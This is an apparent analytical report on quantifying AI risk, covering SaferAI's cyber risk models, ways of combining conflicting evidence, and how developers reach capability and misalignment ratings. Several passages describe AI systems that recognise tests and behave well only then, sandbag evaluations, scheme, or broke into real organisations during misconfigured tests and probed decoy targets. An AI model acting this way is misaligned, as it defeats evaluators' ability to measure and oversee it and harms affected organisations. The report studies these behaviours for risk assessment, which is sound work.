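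In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark scores are at the top. When an assessor enters a model's scores, the probabilities and quantities below them change. The experts estimate each step assuming the attacker has completed the previous one, which partly addresses the skill problem.

The networks combine smaller steps in several ways. Suppose an attacker has two independent methods of breaking into a computer system, with success rates of 30% and 20%. If both must succeed, the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. If the attacker can try only one, it is at most 30%. An assessor who used 44% in this last case would overestimate the attacker's chances by nearly half.

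The cyber models still leave out some important connections. They treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it became easier.

### Repeated random sampling

The $11.7 million in the example comes entirely from best guesses. To estimate how uncertain that figure is, SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for every factor, choosing likely values more often, then calculates the expected annual damage, and repeats this many times. If 10% of the results are above $50 million, the model gives a 10% chance that expected annual damage exceeds $50 million.

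Suppose that the number of attempts, the overall success rate and the damage per attack are each 90% likely to be between a third and three times the best guess. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Expected damage is then 90% likely to be between $1.7 million and $78 million, with about a 10% chance of exceeding $50 million. This range is narrower than the one produced by setting all three factors to their extremes together, because an overestimate of one factor often offsets an underestimate of another.

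The errors no longer offset each other if an expert who is too pessimistic about one factor is too pessimistic about them all. In the worst case, where the errors are perfectly correlated, the range is $0.4 million to $315 million. SaferAI therefore picks one expert at random for each draw and takes all the values from that expert's ranges, which preserves some of the correlation.

The sampling covers only the experts' uncertainty about averages, not variation from year to year, so a single year's losses could be far worse than the range suggests. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, very large losses, and they recommend modelling these separately. Taking more draws makes the calculation more precise but doesn't correct errors in the experts' estimates.

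### Language models as simulated experts

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than SaferAI could feasibly collect from people. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models could make these estimates cheaply enough for assessors to repeat the process whenever threats change. SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert analysed a benchmark task, estimated the effect on a step of the attack, criticised that estimate and then gave a final answer. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

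Murray and colleagues report four checks on these simulated experts.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Can they tell from a description how long a Cybench task took the fastest human team? | They picked up signs of difficulty |
| Do their estimates rise when the AI can solve harder tasks? | Yes, in general |
| Do their estimates respond sensibly to stronger attackers and better defences? | Yes |
| Do they agree with human experts? | They agreed closely with one of two human groups |

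The first three checks test whether the estimates are coherent, but a simulated expert could pass them all and still underestimate the risk by a factor of ten. The comparison with people is more relevant, but the two human groups in the pilot were so far apart that a simulated expert could not agree with both.

Murray and colleagues later compared human and simulated experts on the whole ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if three quantities were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. The simulated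 experts also sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks as well as all the easier ones.

The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates. According to the models, the best AI of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two, which were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall comes from the arithmetic. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

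mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers ranges from 10 to 200, with 20 most likely and a mean of 48. If a simulated expert thinks that AI raises the most likely number to 25, but gives a narrower range of 15 to 40, the mean falls to 26. The model would then show AI reducing the number of attackers, even though the simulated expert's best guess was higher than the baseline's. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, so these results do not show that AI protects large companies from ransomware.

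### From a laboratory result to the risk of an epidemic

Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI made a similar conversion for biological weapons in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a complex pathogen by ten percentage points, and that an operational study also had significant results. He estimated that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. At a constant annual rate, the probability over ten years would rise from 1% to about 6%.

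How much a ten-point rise matters depends heavily on the starting rate. If 2% of undergraduates could do the work without AI, the rise would make six times as many of them capable, but if 10% could, it would only double the number. A study that reported only the rise would be hard to convert into a risk estimate.

A randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) gives some evidence about the assumed rise. They assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only ordinary internet resources. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four and five people. On that assumption, the 95% range for the effect of AI runs from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven, so a ten-point rise looks unlikely for the models in the trial.

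This is less reassuring than it may seem. Even if AI had truly raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 16.6%, a trial of this size would have had only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Completing the core sequence is also not the same as producing a pathogen. Most importantly, the participants used models from mid-2025, and later models may help more. Righetti's 0.6% estimate assumes a particular test result, which the trial didn't produce, so an assessor shouldn't quote it as the current risk. But the trial doesn't prove that the risk is still 0.1% either.

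Other researchers have asked experts about the outcome directly, without building a chain. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected predictions from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI had several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sixfold one, but the similarity only weakly supports either estimate because they involve different capabilities and different epidemics.

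### Poor benchmarks and false precision

The simplest objection to SaferAI's method is that its benchmarks don't match the steps they are used to estimate. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, although several scenarios depend on it. Some experts told SaferAI that the benchmark task had little to do with the step they were estimating. SaferAI agrees that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation.

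If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, its benchmark scores will be too low, and so will every estimate based on them. The experts' ranges don't allow for this, because the experts were told to assume a given level of ability. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would matter more than any other factor if they added it to the networks.

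Critics can also accuse the method of false precision. A figure such as $11.7 million looks like a measurement even when it comes from a handful of people guessing from weak sources. SaferAI doesn't dispute this and advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but argues that numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. In the Cybench pilot, both groups could have called the effect of AI "significant" without discovering that one meant an increase of 13 percentage points and the other an increase of more than 45.

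SaferAI also appeals to the history of nuclear power. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its numbers, and the regulator partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident later that decade began with such minor failures. This is a good argument for building the chain, since the structure was useful even though the numbers were disputed, but a weaker one for trusting the total, particularly as SaferAI hasn't yet compared its models with real incidents.

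### Asking for the total directly

In a comment on SaferAI's post, Fabien argued that experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described the new AI model to them in detail and simply asked how much damage it would do each year. He thought the chain leaves out the most important considerations. For example, if attacks become very profitable, many more criminals will start making them, and if losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. An expert estimating the total can allow for all of this, but SaferAI's risk models hold defences constant and treat the main factors as independent.

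SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and cited older research in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates. It conceded that these studies may not apply to AI, and that errors in combining the parts could cancel the benefit. It also pointed out that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from, so it would be little help in choosing safeguards.

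They also disagreed about how much agreement between experts matters. SaferAI had found that experts reach a consensus more easily on narrow questions. Fabien answered that if experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree with the model that connects the steps, and using SaferAI's model would hide that disagreement. SaferAI suspected that experts who are asked for a total often have different scenarios in mind. The pilot partly supports both views. Even with a single narrow step, participants had to ask how good the victim's defences were and how long the attackers had, so a broader question would probably have caused more confusion. But participants didn't reach a consensus on the narrow question.

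Nobody has tested the two approaches against each other on the same AI risk. SaferAI would like to use both, and to treat a large difference between the totals as a sign that its chain is unrealistic. If experts put the damage in the example at $100 million and the chain gives $11.7 million, SaferAI could ask them what the chain leaves out. It says it hasn't yet had the time or money to do this.

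### Adding other kinds of evidence

SaferAI chose benchmarks because they are cheap and work on any model. Murray and colleagues consider red teaming and controlled trials with human users more comprehensive, but expensive and quickly out of date, since the results apply only to the model tested. They think these results and incident reports should eventually go into the risk models, much as benchmark scores do. Touzet and colleagues likewise call for risk models that assessors update with new evaluations, incidents and red-team results.

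Some of this evidence could replace expert guesses, as the red team's 0.6 did in the estimate of the office assistant's leaks. SaferAI is working on adding cyber ranges, practice networks where a model has to carry out a longer attack. A range could test several steps together and show whether success at one makes success at the next more likely. SaferAI also plans to use transcripts of models' behaviour and records of incidents.

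Incident data could eventually show whether the risk models are right. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal the victim's files. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If they don't see one, the model is probably wrong somewhere, though better defences could also explain the result. AI may not be the only cause of any increase, because criminals' methods are changing at the same time as AI. A comparison group makes the effect of AI easier to isolate, so Murray and colleagues also want to publish predictions before controlled trials begin.

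## Handling conflicting, overlapping and missing evidence

An assessor who adds red-team results and incident reports to a risk model will often have several sources for one step and none for another. The sources may disagree, or one may largely repeat another. Daniel, a computer scientist in Prague, says people who combine evidence often misunderstand dependence between sources, their reliability and the conflicts between them. Averaging handles all of these problems poorly because it hides disagreements, counts repeated results twice and leaves out whatever nobody tested.

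### Counting one finding twice

Suppose two tests of the office assistant each give a result with a likelihood ratio of 10. If the tests are independent, the ratios multiply to 100. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, the assistant then has a 96% chance of being unsafe. If the second test merely repeats the first, the combined ratio is still 10 and the chance is 71%. Both cases follow from one formula:

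combined ratio = ratio of the first result × ratio of the second result, given the first

A test that can only repeat an earlier one has a second ratio of 1. Independence here means that the first result doesn't help predict the second among unsafe systems, or separately among acceptable ones. Two good tests will still tend to agree across all systems, because both results depend on whether the system is safe.

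Even a small overlap between two tests can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose each test flags 80% of unsafe assistants and 8% of acceptable ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. If the tests are independent, two flags have a combined ratio of 100. But if there is a 10% chance that the second test copies the first result, then after a first flag it flags 82% of unsafe assistants and 17% of acceptable ones. Its ratio falls to 4.8, and the combined ratio to 48. With a 50% chance of copying, the combined ratio is only 17. The drop is large because two independent false alarms are rare, so when an acceptable assistant gets two flags, copying is a likely explanation.

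Benchmarks can share prompts. If two benchmarks of 500 prompts have 400 in common, passing both with no failures covers only 600 distinct prompts. If an unsafe system fails 1% of prompts and an acceptable one fails 0.5%, the unsafe system is about 0.05 times as likely as the acceptable one to produce this result. With 1,000 separate prompts, the ratio would be 0.006. Exact copies are easy to find, but similar prompts are harder to judge. Kaur describes AdvBench and HarmBench as partly redundant, although on her distance measures the two are about as far from each other as from ordinary users' questions. A better check would be to run many models on both benchmarks and see whether the same models fail similar items.

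### A shared judge

Tests with entirely different prompts can still share an automated judge. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge model can't recognise a certain kind of failure, in which case every test comes back clean. If the judge works, each test catches an unsafe assistant 90% of the time. Acceptable assistants always pass. After n clean tests,

likelihood ratio = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^n

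| Clean tests | Ratio if the assessor assumes independence | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.000000004 | 0.050 |

After two tests, nearly all the remaining doubt is about the judge, so an eleventh test would add almost no information. The company would learn more by having a person regrade some transcripts, or by giving the judge transcripts that contain known failures. A second judge model would help only if it missed different failures from the first, which is doubtful if both come from the same developer.

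### A model that detects tests

The shared cause can also be inside the model. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy once it infers that it is under test. The test results depend on the model's safety only through this policy. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that any number of tests together can't reveal more about the model's safety than the policy itself would. Adding up what each test could have revealed on its own would overstate the evidence.

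For example, suppose that 90% of unsafe models and all acceptable models would behave well in anything that looked like a test. If an assessor could read a model's policy directly and confirm that it would behave well in such tests, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable would be 0.9. A thousand clean tests can't push the ratio any lower. An assessor who began with a 20% chance that the model was unsafe would end at about 18%.

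Kaur says this is a reason to doubt that cleverer testing will get around her limits on rare harms, but not a proof. It also assumes that one policy governs the model's behaviour in every test. Models voice suspicion in some runs and not in others, so recognition may vary from test to test. If an unsafe model had an independent 80% chance of recognising each test, and misbehaved in half of the tests it didn't recognise, it would pass 20 tests in a row only 12% of the time, so further tests would still be informative. Records of real use are also valuable because the model's policy for tests doesn't affect them, unless the model mistakes real work for a test.

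### Belief and plausibility

Running more tests of the same kind also can't answer a question that nobody has tested. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a way to show how much of a judgement rests on ignorance. It starts with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

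| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is a star? | One of the three visible sides has a star | 1/3 |
| How much belief does the evidence support? | One of the six sides certainly has a star | 1/6 |
| How plausible is a star? | Only two of the six sides certainly don't | 4/6 |

Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Lohn writes the evidence about a claim as a triplet, [for, against, ignorance], which for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

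Suppose testers found that the office assistant fails 0.1% of the time on the kinds of task that make up 70% of its work, but nobody has tested the other 30%, which use a new calendar tool. Quoting 0.1% for all its work assumes that the untested tasks resemble the tested ones, just as the answer of 1/3 does for the die's unseen sides. Without that assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.07% to about 30%. If the company can defend an upper limit of 5% for calendar tasks, the top of the range falls to 1.6%, whereas further tests of email would hardly change it.

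A single probability doesn't show how much is unknown. Lohn discusses a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 and a "sceptical" group put it at 0.001. Written as triplets of evidence for, evidence against and uncertainty, the concerned group's view might be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. Dividing the evidence for extinction by the total evidence for and against it gives the two probabilities. They differ by a factor of 250, although both groups would have the same belief in extinction and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, so these are only possibilities, but one more question to each group could have tested them.

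### Combining sources at 15% and 20%

Lohn then gives the example of two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent pure ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the plausibility is 1.

If the experts instead mean that they have evidence against a catastrophe, their statements partly conflict:

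- Both support a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule, from Dempster–Shafer theory, discards the conflict and rescales the rest. The belief is then 0.03 / (1 − 0.29) = 0.042, and the plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves the belief at 0.03 and raises the plausibility to 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

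Dempster's rule combines the two experts' figures of 15% and 20% into 4%. Bayes' rule gives the same number if the analyst starts from even odds, because each figure then counts as evidence against a catastrophe. But if both experts had started from a base rate of 10%, their figures would be evidence for a catastrophe, and Bayes' rule would combine them into 28%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started can't tell which answer is right.

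All of this assumes that the experts have independent evidence. If they read the same articles and judged them differently, multiplying their conclusions would count the articles twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for this case. The analyst raises each expert's number to a power, with powers that add up to 1, and multiplies the results. With equal weights and no ignorance,

pooled odds = √(15/85 × 20/80) = 0.21

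which is a probability of 17%, between the two experts. It also makes no difference whether the analyst adds a new piece of shared evidence before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity.

If the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and moves the other 70% to ignorance, Lohn also shows, the triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| Treatment of these triplets | Belief | Plausibility |
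|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Yager's rule | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Dempster's and Yager's rules now give nearly the same result because the conflict is only 0.026. The choice between them matters most when the sources strongly conflict, which is when an assessor most needs a rule for combining them.

The brief combines expert judgments, so applying its rules to test results extends its method. Experts can say how much they don't know, but a benchmark produces only a failure rate, so someone has to decide how much weight to assign to ignorance. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust in AI systems, applies the theory to technical evidence, such as high accuracy alongside a privacy risk. It avoids Dempster's rescaling because that could let positive evidence outweigh a strong negative finding. Its rule instead divides the weight of each conflict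 among the claims that produced it, in proportion to their own weights. For the sources at 15% and 20%, this would give a belief of 0.08, about twice Dempster's figure.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while the other is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calculates the conflict between them as 0.9999. The only diagnosis both doctors allow is a tumour, with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling gives 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1, so the rule makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. *DSmT*, a paper on a rival theory, also raises the problem that the result doesn't depend on how small the tumour probabilities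 are. If each doctor gave the tumour one chance in a million, the rule would still make it certain.

Defenders of Dempster's rule say that analysts should check the level of conflict before using it. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that this doesn't repair the rule when the conflict stays high. Defenders also say that the rule assumes completely reliable sources. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes the usual remedy of first discounting each source by its reliability. If each doctor is 90% reliable, the rule then gives a sensible answer, with meningitis and concussion at about 47% each and the tumour at 1%.

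Ordinary probability doesn't avoid the paradox by itself. Multiplying the doctors' numbers as likelihoods also gives a tumour a probability of 1, because each doctor gave zero to the other's main diagnosis. An assessor should therefore almost never enter a zero for a test result, whichever theory they use.

### Pearl's criticism

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, raised a more basic objection. He showed that belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can differ greatly from the probability that the claim is true. An engineer with a broken circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, but belief gives the probability that nothing except a fault in that component could explain the evidence.

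Acting on belief can lead to strange decisions. In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning whatever the filling is, but his belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that he will win while the filling is unknown. If Mary told him the filling, his belief would rise to 1/2 whether it was ham or turkey. Paul might therefore pay to learn the filling, even though the answer can't change his chances. A company could similarly waste money on a test that would raise its belief equally whatever the result.

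The gap between belief and plausibility can also be misleading. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each with equal probability, and a jailer names the second as innocent. Nobody knows how the jailer chooses when the second and third are both innocent, so the chance that the first is guilty could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 1/2, so the gap is zero despite this uncertainty.

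Pearl accepted that belief functions offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but he argued that multiplying likelihoods gives the same final probabilities more simply. He converted evidence that supports a claim to degree p into a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − p). Support of 15% and 20%, with the rest left to ignorance, becomes ratios of 1.18 and 1.25, or 1.47 together. An assessor who had put the chance of catastrophe at 1% would raise it to 1.5%. With belief functions, the same evidence gives a belief of 0.32 and a plausibility of 1, which sounds far more alarming. In his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl called for extensive studies before anyone could apply belief functions safely.

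### Ordinary probability with wide ranges

An assessor who doesn't know an exact probability can still apply probability theory by using a range. Suppose the company thinks, before seeing a red-team result, that the chance the assistant is unsafe is between 5% and 50%. If the result has a likelihood ratio between 3 and 10, Bayes' rule gives a range of 14% to 91%. Pearl notes that such bounds are often too broad to be informative, although they help identify which gaps in knowledge matter. Narrowing the ratio to between 5 and 6 would leave a range of 21% to 86%. Narrowing the starting chance to between 15% and 25% would give a smaller range, 35% to 77%, so the company should first find out how common unsafe assistants are.

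Lohn objects that probability distributions require analysts to assume a shape, such as a bell curve, that they can rarely justify. A plain range avoids this but doesn't show which values are more likely. Lohn also concedes that analysts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and that the different rules can give "strange and varied outcomes". But people may find it easier to judge whether a source is reliable than whether its claim is true. There is no evidence on which approach is more accurate for AI catastrophes, because they are too rare to check predictions against.

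Ranges of ordinary probability are the better default for test results, because testers can measure likelihood ratios with positive controls and use the resulting probabilities directly to calculate expected harm. Lohn's separate questions about the strength of the evidence for and against a risk are still useful, because the answers show whether a 50% rating comes from balanced evidence or from almost none.

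### Finding out why the sources differ

The reason evidence conflicts often matters more than the rule used to combine it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models couldn't scheme, meaning secretly pursue their own goals. Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally, which made them examine it from different angles. They couldn't use the resulting numbers directly because the likelihoods were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. No combination rule can settle the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

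An assessor should therefore compare the conditions of the tests before combining their results.

| What the assessor finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The sources tested different harms, attackers or versions | Keep the results apart and give each its own exposure |
| One source partly repeats another | Multiply by the second ratio only as it stands given the first |
| The sources judged the same evidence differently | Use logarithmic pooling and report the spread |
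| Independent sources tested the same question | Multiply the likelihood ratios |
| One source may be unreliable | Test it on a known case, and discount it until then |
| Nobody tested the question | Report a range or run a test |

Many conflicts disappear at this point. The office assistant's clean benchmark and the leaked file, for example, don't conflict because the two tests concerned different harms. An assessor who missed this might read the benchmark as 0.4 evidence that the assistant is acceptable and the leak as 0.5 evidence that it is unsafe, with the remainder of each assigned to ignorance. Dempster's rule would then wrongly discard 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 as conflict.

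Other conflicts remain even when the tests cover the same version of the assistant. Suppose two red teams try split-document attacks on it, and one succeeds in six of ten tries while the other succeeds in none of ten. If the tries were independent and both teams had the same true success rate, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the teams' methods or set-ups probably differ in a way that neither report mentions. The 30% average describes neither team's results. An outsider needs only one method that works, so the company should plan for 60% until it knows why the results differ. To find out, it can give the first team's documents to the second team. If the documents still work about six times in ten, the second team's own attack was weaker. If they fail, the company should compare the two set-ups before it changes the rating.

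## How AI developers argue from mixed evidence to a rating

Large AI developers face similar conflicts with far more evidence, and they rarely publish a calculation that turns that evidence into a rating. Instead, they argue in a system card, a long document of test results published with a new model, that the model has or hasn't reached a threshold the company set. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework, which calls them Critical Capability Levels. According to Kumari, OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, while Google combines automated tests with human red teaming and reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities.

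Two ratings from September 2026, one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, show how these arguments work.

### Why Opus 5.5 reached one biological threshold and not the next

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. As Anthropic explains in the Mythos 5.1 card, a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its argument against CB-2 has five steps:

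1. Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.
2. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1.
3. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1.
4. Those weaknesses limit how well a model can replace a scarce expert.
5. Opus 5.5 therefore falls short of CB-2 too.

| Kind of evidence | Finding for Opus 5.5 | Part in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The whole set of chemical and biological tests | Modest differences from Mythos 5.1 | Let Anthropic carry over the older rating |
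| Weaknesses seen in earlier testing | Several remained | Decided against CB-2 |
| Graders' estimate of the time experts would need to repeat the work without the model | 8.4 working days | Did not change the rating |
| Biological safeguards | The same as for Fable 5.1 | Supported release but had no effect on the capability rating |

The time estimate rose to 15 working days in Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.2, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams had used the model on two scenarios. In one, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other, about rare earths. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2, like earlier models, cited research that was only superficially relevant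 and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Anthropic gave these failures of judgement more weight than the time saved. That is reasonable if an attacker would rely on the model's judgement, but less reassuring if the attacker already has a competent biologist, who could discard the bad ideas and still save weeks of work.

A rating depends on the wording of the threshold as well as the evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the test for novel weapons. A model previously met the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", but now it must "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". A model that saves an expert team eight working days could arguably meet the old test but not the new one. In the policy, Anthropic called the change a revision, but in the Opus 4.8 card it called the change a clarification. thezvi considers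 it a weakening because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach.

When a developer carries over a rating from an older model, it also carries over the uncertainty in that rating. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". If, for example, it was 85% confident in that judgement and 95% confident that nothing new in Opus 5.5 mattered, it could be only about 81% confident that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2, before considering any other doubts. Modest differences can also add up over a long series of models. If ten successive models each improve by 5%, the last is 63% better than the model before the first of them.

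### How misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rated Claude Opus 5's misalignment risk by comparison. It had rated Fable 5 as very low risk, and it gave Opus 5 the same rating because Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of one model, so the disclosure weakened the comparison behind Opus 5's rating.

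Anthropic raised the rating to low in its August risk report because of such disclosures and kept it there for Opus 5.5, even though the new model's own test results suggested lower risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model on its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was also much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse.

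| Kind of evidence | Finding | Part in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | Best audit scores to date | Did not lower the rating |
| Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations | Earlier models had broken into real organisations | Decided the change to "low" |
| The argument in the August risk report | Overall risk still low | Carried over to Opus 5.5 |

It makes sense that the incidents outweighed the audit. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's risk very low partly because of its alignment tests, which evidently hadn't ruled out this kind of behaviour. A better score on a similar test is therefore weak evidence that the problem is gone.

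The labels are vague. Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". For Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) reported very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The risk can therefore rise while the label stays the same. Without numerical limits, outsiders cannot tell how much it rose before Anthropic moved to "low".

### How Astra went from "cannot rule out" to Critical

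OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines High as the ability either to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

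- With no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems that are in real use, and turn them into working exploits.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyber-attack against hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal.

A model could therefore reach High by producing a single zero-day exploit. To meet the first condition for Critical, it would have to produce such exploits for many systems without help.

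On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI based this judgement on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It hadn't yet classified the model as Critical, but it restricted Astra's network and tool access, monitored its reasoning for risky actions and paused internal work that didn't meet the new controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model.

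| Kind of evidence | Finding | Part in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark of known flaws | 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Weak support, because Astra might have seen the flaws in training |
| New internal benchmark | Much higher success than Sol on 20 recent flaws, and two zero-days found along the way | Answered much of the concern about training data |
| Expert-led assessments | Working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Probably decided the rating |
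| Tests of the model's own conduct | No attempts to attack surrounding systems | No part in the capability rating, but supported release |

The Sol score comes from The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, which also gives Astra's knowledge cut-off as 30 April 2026. The 20 flaws in the internal benchmark were all in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. They became public between June and August, after that cut-off, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them.

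OpenAI says it based its conclusion on all the evidence together. The expert-led work was probably decisive, because only new flaws in hardened systems match the definition of Critical, and a perfect score on known flaws doesn't show that a model can find new ones. In the browser assessment, Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary account into one with full control.

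There is still a gap between this evidence and the definition. OpenAI's announcement describes a browser and an operating system but doesn't explain how many systems count as "many" or how much the experts guided Astra. But an attacker could do great harm with one widely used browser, and a mistaken Critical rating would mainly mean that OpenAI takes extra precautions. A developer that wanted to rate the same evidence High could have cited the same gap to justify it.

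OpenAI decided whether it could release the model in a separate step from the capability rating. It considered two ways the model could lead to harm, misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model, and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The evidence included a test with decoy targets based on the Hugging Face incident. Sol tried to access the decoys in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. AISI's supply-chain simulation later ranked the two models in the opposite order, so the claim that Astra is OpenAI's most aligned model depends heavily on the choice of test.

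### Four rules for reaching a rating

The documents use four rules that averages and probability formulas don't capture well. The names here are only labels for the developers' reasoning.

| Rule | Reasoning | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
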